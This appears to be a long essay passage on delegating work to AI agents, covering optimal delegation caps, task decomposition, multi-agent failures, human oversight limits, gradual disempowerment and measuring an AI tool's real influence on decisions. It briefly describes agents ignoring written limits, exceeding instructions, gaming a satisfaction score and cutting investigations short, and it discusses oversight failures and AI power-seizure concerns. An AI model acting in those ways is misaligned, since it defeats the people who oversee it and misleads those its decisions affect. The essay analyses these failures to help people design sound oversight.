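The slope is zero at c = 1 − b, negative below it and positive above it, so the best cap is 1 − b. At that cap, the expected loss is b² − 4b³/3. For b = 0.2, the best cap is 0.8 and the expected loss is about 0.029.

In the shop example, the best cap is £20. The agent hits this cap whenever the fair credit is above £15, because it would otherwise give £5 too much. Fair credits between £15 and £25 average £20, so £20 is the amount the shop would choose if it knew only that the agent had hit the cap. The cap also never does worse than having no limit, because when it applies, £20 is at most £5 from the fair amount, and the agent would have been off by £5 anyway.

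| Agent's bias | Fixed action | No limit | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (£1.25) | 0.083 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 (£5) | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 (£7.50) | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 (£10) | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 (£12.50) | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

The row for a bias of 0.3 is the clearest case of a narrow role requiring less trust. Without a cap, the shop loses more by using this agent than by giving everyone £12.50. With a cap of £17.50, it loses about a third less with the agent than without one. Delegation without a cap is worthwhile only if the bias is below about 0.29, but with the right cap it is worthwhile for any bias below 0.5. For a nearly unbiased agent, the cap makes almost no difference.

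The calculation compares caps only with other caps, but more elaborate rules don't help in this case either. Suppose the shop also banned a range of credits in the middle. An agent that wanted to give one of those credits would choose the nearer end of the gap, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, so it would be just as generous on average but less accurate. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that no fixed set of permitted actions beats the cap. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that adding randomness doesn't beat it either. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that even without uniform θ and constant bias, permitting one unbroken range of actions is still best if the agent's preferences are close enough to the delegator's.

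### When one cap is not the best limit

This result depends on conditions that may not hold for a real delegator. One is that θ can take any value in a range. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, show that when θ has only a finite number of possible values, the best rule usually excludes some middle actions to stop the agent from compromising. Their example is a jury that may be too keen to reach a verdict. The judge tells the jurors to convict on a lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, so they can't use it as a compromise when they disagree about murder.

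Removing intermediate options can keep a small bias from affecting decisions. If every complaint deserves either nothing or £25, the shop should permit only those two credits. An agent that would like to give £5 too much would then get every case right, because it still prefers £0 to £25 when nothing is due. Under a £20 cap, it would get every case wrong by £5. Similarly, because the benefits tool can only put claims in one of two queues, a slight preference for the faster queue can change the result only for claims near the borderline.

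The example also assumes that the agent already knows what is fair. Ball and Gao study an agent that has to spend effort to find out, and may fail. With a uniform θ and any bias up to 0.25, the best rule always bans a range of actions around the one the agent would choose if it had learned nothing. The shop's agent would choose £17.50 in that case, the average fair credit plus £5. Banning credits around that figure makes guessing less attractive to the agent, and the shop should also raise the cap above £20 to make investigating more worthwhile. In some cases a delegator does better with a slightly biased agent than with an unbiased one, because she can ban the action the agent would prefer when uninformed and still permit the one she would prefer. An AI agent that cuts an investigation short to save time or computing might call for a rule of this kind.

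The delegator may also not know the agent's bias. Suppose the shop thinks its agent is equally likely to be fair or £10 too generous. The average bias is still £5, but the best single cap drops from £20 to about £18, because the cap depends on the average squared bias, which gives more weight to the larger bias. Tanner (2018) proved in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* that giving every agent the same cap is still the best policy if large errors hurt the delegator disproportionately enough. Otherwise, she should offer several sets of terms and let agents with different biases choose different ones.

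### Where AI agents break the assumptions

In these economic models, the agent takes one action, and the delegator can tell whether she permitted it. The shop's payment system can record the size of a credit, but an agent that writes to customers can also promise that someone will "make it right next month", which a cap on credits doesn't cover. The agent can also issue three £20 credits for the same late parcel, each within the cap, for a total of £60. To get the protection described in the models, the delegator has to limit the total per complaint or per week and make sure the system that tracks the total includes all the money.

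The models also assume that the cap is enforced, so the agent cannot take an action above it. But an agent can misread or ignore a limit written in its instructions, as many of the agents in the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected did with plain instructions. If the shop writes "no more than £20" in the prompt but gives the agent unrestricted access to payments, the shop keeps only formal authority over larger credits and the agent has real authority, in the sense of Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. A payment system that rejects anything over £20 comes much closer to what the models assume.

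The hardest assumption to fix is that an AI agent's bias is a single number that stays the same from case to case. Nobody has measured such a number, and it may not exist. The shop's agent might be £5 too generous with polite customers, £15 too generous with ones who threaten a bad review, and stingy with people who write in broken English. A cap would limit the second error but not the third, which would require a minimum credit or a different agent.

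Herrmann and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume that a delegator knows an AI's bias, so their model treats both values and capability as uncertain. But they too assume an agent with consistent preferences, and they acknowledge that systems built on neural networks may not have them. They argue that their results are still informative, because if broad delegation requires near-perfect alignment even from a transparent and rational agent, it can only be harder to justify with an opaque one. This is a good defence of the theorem against delegating everything, but a weaker defence of the favourable results about particular classes of decision, because a role that is safe to give an agent with stable preferences may not be safe to give one whose preferences shift with the wording of a request.

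Experience can partly make up for not knowing the bias. The extended version by Herrmann and colleagues treats repeated delegation as a learning problem, in which the delegator tries delegating and deciding alone, and gradually favours whichever has worked better. In simulations, a standard learning method settled on the right choice as long as the payoffs didn't vary too much. They caution that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A narrow role keeps the stakes low while the delegator learns. After 200 credits of up to £20, the shop will have a fair idea of how generous its agent is with small complaints, but little idea of what the agent would do with £500.

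### A limit need not be a sentence

All of these results depend on the limit itself, not on how it is expressed. A table of 300 permissions, a contract or one of the scope records that OpenAI suggests can bound an agent as tightly as "may offer up to £20 in credit". In the basic economic model, the best limit is easy to state because it is a single number. A limit with a gap in the middle, or with different terms for different agents, would be clumsy to put in a sentence, and a delegator who insisted on doing so might settle for a worse limit. If the shop dropped the gap because "up to £20" reads better, its credits would be less carefully judged.

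The theory therefore supports only part of the describability test. It gives a delegator good reason to reject "looks after our customers", but no reason to prefer a one-sentence limit to a long one that the shop's software enforces equally well. Any reason to prefer the shorter limit must depend on the people who use it. For example, a manager checking the week's credits can remember one sentence but not 300 permissions.

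## Splitting a task until each part can be described

Some jobs are too large or too mixed to describe honestly in one sentence. A delegator can split such a job into smaller tasks, hand over the ones she can describe, and keep or redesign the rest. For example, the shop could separate "answers questions about delivery dates" from the rest of "looks after our customers". Researchers call this decomposition. The delegator has to know when to stop splitting, and whether the parts will still do the job once she puts them back together.

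### Splitting until someone can check the result

Tomašev and colleagues propose a stopping rule that they call "contract-first decomposition". The delegator, who may be a person or another AI agent, settles how to verify a result before assigning the work. Their framework goes roughly like this:

1. The delegator looks at how complex the task is, how much a failure would matter and what resources the work needs. This helps her decide which parts can run side by side and which have to wait for others.
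2. For each part, she asks whether anyone available can verify the result precisely, for example with an automated test or a formal proof.
3. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, she splits that part and asks again.
4. She marks the parts that need a person, either because no suitable agent is available or because the field calls for human judgment.
5. She draws up several plans, estimates the success rate, cost and duration of each with the agents on offer, and keeps the runners-up in case circumstances change.
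6. She writes a specification for each part, with its role, its resource limits, how often the agent must report, and what proof of ability the agent needs.

When the work comes back, she can inspect it herself or send it to a trusted auditor, and she treats it as finished only after it passes. The procedure takes time, so Tomašev and colleagues would skip it for short, predictable and unimportant tasks.

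Some tasks can't be split into parts that can each be described. Tomašev and colleagues give "design a compelling logo" as an example of a highly subjective task. Splitting it into colours, lettering and shape would only produce three smaller matters of taste. For such tasks, they want a person to say what counts as good and give feedback over several rounds.

### Splitting until someone can describe the part

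Another option, based on the describability test, is to stop splitting the task when every part has a true and informative role description. The two rules often give different stopping points for the shop's customer agent.

| Part of "looks after our customers" | Can the shop describe it? | Can the shop verify it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about delivery dates from the courier's records | Yes | Yes, by comparing the replies with the records |
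| Offers up to £20 in credit when a complaint seems fair; the support manager reviews the offers every Friday | Yes | It can verify the amount but not the fairness |
| Drafts apologies, which a member of staff reads and sends | Yes | Only by reading them |
| Raises the average satisfaction score | No, since almost any action might raise it | Yes, from the score |

The last row shows how a delegator who cares only about checking could stop splitting the task too early. An agent could raise the score by refunding everyone, or by sending the survey only to customers who seem happy. Tomašev and colleagues' method would probably catch this at the last step, because the specification must also state the role and its limits.

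More often, describability lets the delegator stop splitting a task sooner. The shop can describe the credit role in one sentence, but nobody can easily verify that a complaint "seems fair", so contract-first decomposition would keep splitting the role. One part could look up whether the parcel was late, another could check whether the customer has already had a credit, and a third could read the amount off a table. Software can check all three. Someone must still decide whether anything else about the complaint deserves money, such as a birthday present that arrived a day after the birthday. That decision is as hard to verify as the original one, and it now goes to a person.

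Whether the extra splitting is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. With a £20 cap and a weekly review, the shop probably doesn't need to split the judgment of fairness. If the agent could close customers' accounts, the shop should split it further.

A task can also be split too far. "Copies the order number into a form" is clear but leaves out what the form is for, and a delegator could make any job pass the test by cutting it into pieces that small. It is better to stop at the largest parts she can describe. A poor split may also be worse than none. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites research on 10,000 agent runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than no plan. There is also evidence against splitting by default. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding that single agents often matched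 or beat teams of agents with the same tools and information, at a much lower cost.

The case for checking each part comes down to how errors accumulate. Suppose an agent gets each part of a job right 95 percent of the time, and an error in one part doesn't make errors in the others more likely. For a job with 20 parts, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now suppose that somebody checks every part, and that the checks catch and correct 80 percent of the errors. Only 1 percent of the parts are then still wrong, and the chance of 20 correct parts is

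0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

Describing a part doesn't catch errors in it, so a delegator who stops splitting once each part can be described gets the second figure only if she can also check the parts. Both calculations assume that 20 correct parts make a correct whole, and the history of decomposition gives good reasons to doubt that.

### From amplification to role architectures

AI safety researchers began splitting tasks into parts to solve a training problem. Developers improve a model by having people judge its work, which fails when the work is too long or specialised for anyone to judge. In 2018 Paul Christiano and two colleagues proposed a method called amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, models answer those, and the person uses the answers to judge or solve the hard question. The easier questions can be split again until a person can supervise each one directly.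 A single model can then learn to do the whole job, which is called distillation. Christiano and his colleagues tested this only on simple algorithmic tasks.

The research organisation Ought worked on a similar idea called factored cognition. It hoped to divide reasoning into small workspaces, each holding one question that a person could answer, so that an AI could learn to imitate and extend the process. In 2020 Ought did not know how many real tasks could be divided this way, and the question is still open.

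In the best-known test on a realistic task, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A simple program cut each book into passages and the model summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until a single summary covered the book. For context, it could also see earlier summaries from the level it was working on. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. They didn't have to read the book, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given. Without the splitting, each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much.

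Wu and colleagues tested the result on the 40 most popular books of 2020, having two people read each book and rate the summaries. The best model scored six out of seven on just over 5 percent of its summaries and five on just over 15 percent. Some human summaries got the same marks, but on average the model did much worse than people. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next.

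Some of these mistakes would have been hard to spot by looking at one part alone. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the summaries could miss a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each detail is too small for a chapter summary even when the feeling is a main theme of the book. Every part of this system had the same clear role, "summarises the text it receives", and an agent could perform that role well each time and still leave out the theme.

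Current models can take in a whole novel at once, so the 2021 scores are a poor guide to how well AI summarises books today. The loss of context still matters, because people continue to split work among agents. The experiment also shows a benefit for oversight, since someone who doubts an individual fact in the final summary can trace it back through the levels to the original passage.

Eric Drexler's 2023 essay *Role Architectures* extends decomposition from training to the use of finished models. He too favours narrow roles, because a model is much easier to make safe when its inputs and actions are limited. A large project would have separate roles for proposing plans, evaluating them, carrying them out and revising them. These roles are easy to create, since one model can fill many of them with different prompts. People would choose among the options, and AI systems would help by evaluating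 and explaining them.

Drexler's design doesn't require any of the models to be fully reliable. He wants the stakes of each proposal or action kept low, and plans carried out a little at a time so that people can revise them. The design also relies on short, separate tasks after which the model retains nothing. He accepts that some work needs lasting memory and suggests keeping that memory in a form people can read and audit. An agent's role description should mention any such memory, because what the agent learned in one role can affect what it does in the next.

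### Whether people supervise split work better

If decomposition helps oversight, people should judge a task better after somebody has divided it for them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, come closest to testing this. They recruited more than 420 people online and gave them questions on general knowledge, long texts, expert science and deception by AI systems. They also tried splitting 191 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and passed the ones it was unsure about to a person. It then combined all the answers into one.

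| Type of question | Change in accuracy with splitting, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Comprehension of long texts (QuALITY) | +25 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 |
| Factual questions that need a web search (FACTS Search) | +10 |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 |

These figures come from very few questions. The least confident tenth of GPQA Diamond is about 15 questions, and Xu and colleagues reserved some of those for tuning their method. The large gain on long texts is weak evidence about human supervision, because people received only 0.5 percent of the subtasks there and the model must have done nearly all the work. The paper is also inconsistent about whether participants saw the model's answers to the subtasks. This matters because the same study found that people who saw the model's suggestions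 improved mainly where the suggestions were right.

The zero on deception is the most useful result for anyone deciding how to split a task. When the model received a conversation and had to help people judge whether an AI was behaving suspiciously, it split up the topic of the conversation instead. A chat about gardening became several subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the AI was being deceptive. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a review, says the model lost the objective when it split the task.

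All the gardening subtasks were easy to describe, so a delegator who looked only at them would have approved the split. She also needs to compare the subtasks with the purpose of the original task. The shop's list above has the same flaw. It covers delivery dates, credits and apologies, but it doesn't include noticing that customers are unhappy about something new.

Xu and colleagues measured how well people answered questions, which differs from supervising an agent that acts. Their participants were also not experts, so specialists might have avoided the collapse on graduate-level science. The results suggest that splitting helps on some tasks that divide into independent questions but can make performance much worse on others.

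### Clear parts and an unclear whole

Teams of AI agents show what happens when somebody divides a job into well-labelled roles. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven systems in which several language models work together and, with six expert annotators, sorted the failures into 14 types. Disobeying a role accounted for only 1.5 percent of failures, which suggests that unclear roles were not the main problem. Disobeying the task specification accounted for 11.8 percent. Many of the other failures arose between agents or in checking the result, for example when agents misunderstood one another or nobody tested the output properly.

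Clearer roles still helped. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents acting as chief executive, programmer and so on. When Cemri and colleagues improved its role descriptions without changing the underlying model or the user's request, its success rate rose by 9.4 percent. This is some of the most direct evidence that better role descriptions improve results. The gain was worthwhile for a small amount of writing, though most of the system's other problems remained.

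*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains why individual agents are a poor guide to how the whole system will behave. Interactions between agents can make existing kinds of failure more or less common, and can produce failures that no agent would produce alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* says that nobody can tell from a system's design alone which of the 14 types of failure it will have.

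The shop could run into this with honest descriptions throughout. Suppose it uses four agents:

- One labels each complaint as mild, serious or urgent.
- One offers up to £20 in credit, depending on the label.
- One records a complaint as settled if the customer doesn't write again within a week.
- One answers customers with unsettled complaints first.

Each sentence is true, and each agent does its job. But a customer who writes politely in poor English may get the label "mild" and therefore a small credit. If she gives up and doesn't reply, the shop counts her as satisfied and puts her at the back of the queue next time. Together, the agents give better treatment to customers who complain more fluently. No one at the shop chose that policy, and it doesn't appear in any of the four descriptions.

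After splitting a job, the delegator should also try to describe the whole system in one sentence. Here, an accurate description might be "decides how quickly and generously we treat each customer; nobody reviews the pattern". Writing it would show the shop what is missing, but the shop can't write it from the four descriptions alone. Somebody has to follow a few dozen complaints from start to finish.

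### Finding the part that failed

Splitting a task into parts is supposed to help the delegator find which part caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested this with failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then tried to identify both. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent and 14.2 percent for the step. The task was also hard for the annotators, who were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their answers.

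Newer methods do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3 percent for the agent and 50 percent for the step, after filtering irrelevant details out of the record. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, used the records Zhang and colleagues collected. Their method found the agent in 66.7 percent of cases and the step in 54 percent for software-generated systems, but only 58.6 and 31 percent for hand-built ones. So even with this method, a shop whose system resembles the hand-built ones would misidentify the step that ruined an order more than two times in three.

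An example from Guo and colleagues shows why a list of roles isn't enough. A team of agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. A piece of code gave the right answer, Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the answer stayed wrong at every later step because other agents passed the mistake on.

BLADE therefore examines the handovers. It estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on, then judges whether the decision used the information from those steps faithfully, repeated an existing error or added a new one. Knowing which steps depended on which gave mixed results, but adding the judgments about how agents used the information raised accuracy on the step by 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four sets of records where Guo and colleagues tested this. Checking every possible handover was usually no better than checking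 the 13 to 23 percent that looked important.

This suggests describing the handovers as well as the roles when splitting a job. The description "Offers credit according to the complaint's label" would be more useful if it added "and reads the complaint itself before offering less than £5". The shop is responsible whichever agent made the mistake, but it needs to find the fault to fix it.

Long chains of delegation make this harder. Suppose the shop's agent hires a courier company's agent, which hires a third agent to trace a parcel. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the shop may have no contract with the third agent and no way to watch it. They suggest that each agent monitor the next and pass up a signed report. The shop would then be trusting the courier's agent to judge the third agent's work, so "traces lost parcels" would be a description of work that nobody at the shop has seen.

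### The job left for people

In contract-first decomposition, the parts that software can't do or check go to people, who can end up with a job made of tasks that fit together badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industries such as chemical plants and power stations. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate, often because they consider the human operator unreliable, and leave the operator with the remaining tasks.

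Two of these tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are poorly suited to both in a highly automated plant. Even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades because the machine now does the work that kept the operator in practice. Operators also tend to be needed in unusual situations, when the work is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

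The same difficulties appear when people oversee AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) observes that organisations use an AI system only if it is very good at its task, which makes its errors hard to find, and that looking for them is tiring and frustrating. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected results, whereas Bainbridge's bored operators might have sat back. But they failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

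So the delegator should also apply the describability test to the human's job. The shop's sentence for its agent ends with "the support manager reviews the offers every Friday". If the agent makes 400 offers a week and each proper review takes three minutes, the manager would need 20 hours, and on a normal Friday she has perhaps one. An accurate description would be "the support manager reads 20 of the week's 400 offers, chosen at random, and can reverse any of them".

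The shop can use that sentence to work out how likely the review is to catch a mistake. If 20 of the 400 offers are wrong, the manager has about a 65 percent chance of seeing at least one. If only four are wrong, her chance is about 19 percent. Both figures assume she recognises a wrong offer when she reads it, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed defects. The shop might decide the review is good enough for £20 credits, but it would be a poor safeguard for closing accounts, where four mistakes a week could do serious harm.

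The human's description needs to answer the same four questions as the AI's. "Keeps an eye on the agents" answers them no better than "looks after our customers" did. The third question, about what the person may change without asking, is especially important because a manager who can see a wrong credit but needs her boss's permission to reverse it has little control. For a person, the description should also cover how much time she has and how she stays able to do the work. The shop could have her settle ten complaints a week without the agent, which would keep her in practice and give her something to compare the agent's offers with.

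Workers may also take instructions from the system. Tomašev and colleagues note that software in ride-hailing and logistics already assigns people tasks and sets their targets, and that a growing body of research links this to stress, health risks and worse jobs. If an AI delegator splits a project and assigns some parts to people, they may have as little context about the whole as the model that was given one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*.

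Drexler's architecture avoids much of this because he gives people the definite role of choosing between plans and arranges the AI roles around it. A delegator can do the same on a small scale by describing the human's job before she splits up the rest. If she can't describe a job that a person could do well in the time available, the split is wrong, even if the other parts are clear.

### When every delegation is reasonable

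A delegator can follow all this advice and still lose control gradually. Suppose the benefits office starts with its sorting tool and the next year adds an agent that drafts letters to claimants, then one that summarises medical evidence, then one that forecasts how many caseworkers the office needs. Each passes the test and has a named person who decides, and nobody ever proposes delegating the running of the office. But after five years the caseworkers see claims only as summaries, in an order that a tool chose, and the office has hired no one who remembers doing it differently.

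Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can withhold their cooperation. As AI takes over more of the work, these institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them. Competition pushes each organisation to delegate, since a firm that keeps slower and more expensive humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. The changes can also reinforce each other, for example when companies that no longer depend on workers use their wealth to shape laws. In their account, people can lose influence even if every AI does its task exactly as described and none deceives its owner or tries to seize power.

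Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that he doubted this could happen if developers had solved how to make each AI do what its user intends, at little extra cost. People could then ask their AIs where things were heading and how to protect their own interests, and have the AIs act on the answer. He was more worried about a small group using AI to take power from everyone else.

This reply is strong where the trouble comes from ignorance. The manager of the benefits office might well change course if a good adviser told her that her staff could no longer assess a claim unaided. The reply is weaker where the trouble comes from competition. A shop owner may understand that every shop would be better off keeping people in charge, but still be unable to afford to do it alone. She would need an agreement or a law that also bound her competitors, which her AI adviser could help her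 argue for but couldn't impose. Greenblatt's condition is also hard to meet, given how often today's agents exceed their instructions.

People might also keep control without doing the work, as shareholders control companies they have never visited, but only if they can still use their formal authority. Shareholders can usually replace a failing chief executive, but an office whose staff no longer know how to assess claims can't easily replace its tools with caseworkers.

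The describability test covers one delegation at a time, so it misses this kind of accumulation unless someone applies it to all the delegations together. An organisation can do that; once a year, the benefits office could try to describe honestly, in one sentence, what its staff still decide, and have them process a day's claims without any of the tools to see whether they still can. No one can do the same for an economy, where millions of separate firms and households each make their own delegations.

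## Whether the description is true

A benefits office can, in good faith, give a wrong description of which decisions its staff still make, because the manager knows the rule but nobody has checked what happens on a busy afternoon. An honest role description therefore requires investigating what staff actually do.

### The publicity test

Moral philosophers have long distrusted policies that work only while people don't know about them. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the person taking it could not make its guiding principle public. He reasoned that if a plan can succeed only in secret because everyone would resist it once they knew, the resistance must come from an injustice in the plan. John Rawls set a related condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People must be able to accept the principles that govern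 a just society while knowing that everyone else knows them too. This rules out institutions that depend on widespread misunderstanding.

A delegator can apply the test by imagining a notice at the front door that accurately describes what the AI does. Suppose a benefits office's notice would have to read "our software decides most claims, and a caseworker clicks to confirm". If that notice would lead claimants to demand a proper review and the regulator to open an inquiry, the office is relying on people to believe a milder description. It may still have a good reason to use the software, but it should be able to give that reason while telling the public what the software does.

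Some secrecy is compatible with the test. An office that looks for fraud can't publish the exact signals that trigger a check, since fraudsters would avoid them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep something secret if it openly defends the decision to do so. The office could therefore publish the tool's role, "software picks some claims for a fraud check, and an investigator decides what to do about them", and withhold only the signals.

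Kant warned that passing the test doesn't make a policy just. Someone with overwhelming power doesn't need to hide anything, so a dominant employer could announce that its software dismisses people without appeal and keep using it. The description would be honest, but the delegation would still be unjust. The test also doesn't catch a delegator who is mistaken, because she would state her mistake in good faith. To avoid that, she needs evidence about how much the tool influences results and what it can access.

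### "A person makes the decision"

People often understate an AI's influence by saying that the software advises and a person decides. SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts, gave this kind of answer to a woman called OQ in court papers. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions about contracts.

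In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not accept that this settled the matter. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that producing a score is itself a decision when a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise OQ could not have got an explanation of the score from either company, because SCHUFA would not officially have decided anything and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

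The judgment makes a tool's legal status depend on its real influence, as the describability test does. But the CJEU set no figure for how strongly a lender must rely on a score. It also accepted the German court's finding that lenders rely on the score, and had no measurement of how much they do. The fact that banks refuse almost everyone with a low score doesn't show what they would have done without it. A loan officer who read the same applicants' bank statements might have turned many of them down anyway.

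Poland's job centres came closer to a measurement, because they recorded how often clerks disagreed with the computer. From 2014, a scoring system used 24 pieces of information, such as age, gender and disability, to place each unemployed person in one of three groups. The group determined what help the person could apply for, and in practice the roughly 30 percent of people with the most serious difficulties were offered little. The government meant the tool to be advisory, so clerks could refuse its results. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they refused just under one in 100. Most lacked the time to consider individual results, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

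Staff didn't seem to think the tool was good enough to explain a rate that low. In the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 percent wanted the system changed. In many areas the computer in effect made the final decision, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. The description "a clerk decides" was therefore true only in some Polish towns. The government decided to abolish the system after a ruling by the Constitutional Court and criticism from campaigners and auditors.

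For the American health insurer Cigna, the evidence is the time doctors spent on each claim. Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that Cigna's software checked each test or procedure against a list of acceptable diagnoses. Doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

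Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The letter refusing payment had a Cigna medical director's signature, which served as a role description because it implied that a doctor had considered the case. Van Terheyden knew nothing about the software. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

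If the former employees are right, this arrangement does badly on the publicity test. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The software was easy to describe, since it only matched procedures to diagnoses, but the company would have struggled to publish a description of the doctor's part.

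### Measuring how much the tool decides

Review time can show that a review was inadequate only in extreme cases. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who takes three minutes may have been thinking carefully or doing something else. The override rate, the share of cases in which a reviewer departs from the AI's recommendation, is easy to collect but ambiguous. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers follow the tool, or that they would have reached the same answers without it.

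An office can tell these apart by having caseworkers judge claims without seeing what the tool recommended. Suppose that a tool recommends denying 300 benefit claims, and caseworkers who see the recommendations deny 297 of them. The office then has the same 300 claims reviewed blind. Here are two possible results, with invented figures:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials the tool recommends | 300 | 300 |
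| Denials when caseworkers see the recommendation | 297 | 297 |
| Override rate | 3 / 300 = 1% | 3 / 300 = 1% |
| Denials when caseworkers review blind | 240 | 297 |
| Net outcomes the tool changes | 297 − 240 = 57 | 297 − 297 = 0 |

In Office A, 57 more people are denied than if the caseworkers had worked alone. The tool causes about one in five denials, so the description "a caseworker decides each one" is misleading. Office B has the same override rate, but there it is consistent with independent judgment.

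The figure of 57 is a net difference. Of the 300 claims, blind reviewers approved 60 and the caseworkers who saw the recommendations approved three. If those three are among the 60, the outcome changed for 57 claims. If none of them are, it changed for 63, because the tool turned 60 approvals into denials and three denials into approvals. An office can find the actual number by comparing the two decisions on each claim.

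Even in Office B, caseworkers might be approving the tool's recommendations unread. If the tool happens to agree with what they would have said, it would not be changing any totals today, but nobody would notice if an update made it worse. The office could check how long reviews take, or run a drill that includes some recommendations it knows to be wrong.

Caseworkers who review the same claims twice may remember them. Using different caseworkers avoids this, but two people often disagree about a claim even when neither has seen a recommendation. It is probably better to hide the recommendation in a random half of new cases. If Office A did this with 600 recommended denials, and caseworkers denied 99 percent of the claims where they saw the recommendation and 80 percent of those where they didn't, the gap would be 19 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 14 to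 24. With only 30 claims in each half, the interval would be roughly 4 to 34, too wide to show much more than that the tool has some effect.

A public employment service in Switzerland has already run an experiment of this form during ordinary work. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed 3,183 job seekers in the canton of Fribourg, whose 86 caseworkers used software that predicted how long each person would stay unemployed. The software made a prediction for everyone but showed it to the caseworker in only a randomly chosen half of the cases. The caseworkers also recorded their own predictions before seeing the software's. With this design, caseworkers may learn patterns in the software's predictions from the cases where they see them and apply those patterns to the rest, so the comparison would understate the software's influence.

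A more serious objection to the blind measure is that it doesn't distinguish between using a tool's information and deferring to its recommendation. A doctor who almost always follows blood tests would also make different decisions without them, but nobody concludes that the laboratory decides. If the benefits tool has found undeclared income in payroll records, a caseworker who reads those records and denies the claim has used her judgment. So blind reviewers should see every fact the tool found, but not its recommendation.

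Office A could separate the two effects with a third group of claims. Suppose caseworkers deny 240 claims when they see neither the tool's findings nor its recommendation, 285 when they see only the findings, and 297 when they see both. The findings account for 45 of the extra denials and the recommendation for only 12, so "a caseworker decides, using information that our software collects" would be a fair description. If caseworkers who saw only the findings denied 243, the recommendation would account for 54 of the extra denials, and that description would be nearly as misleading as the original.

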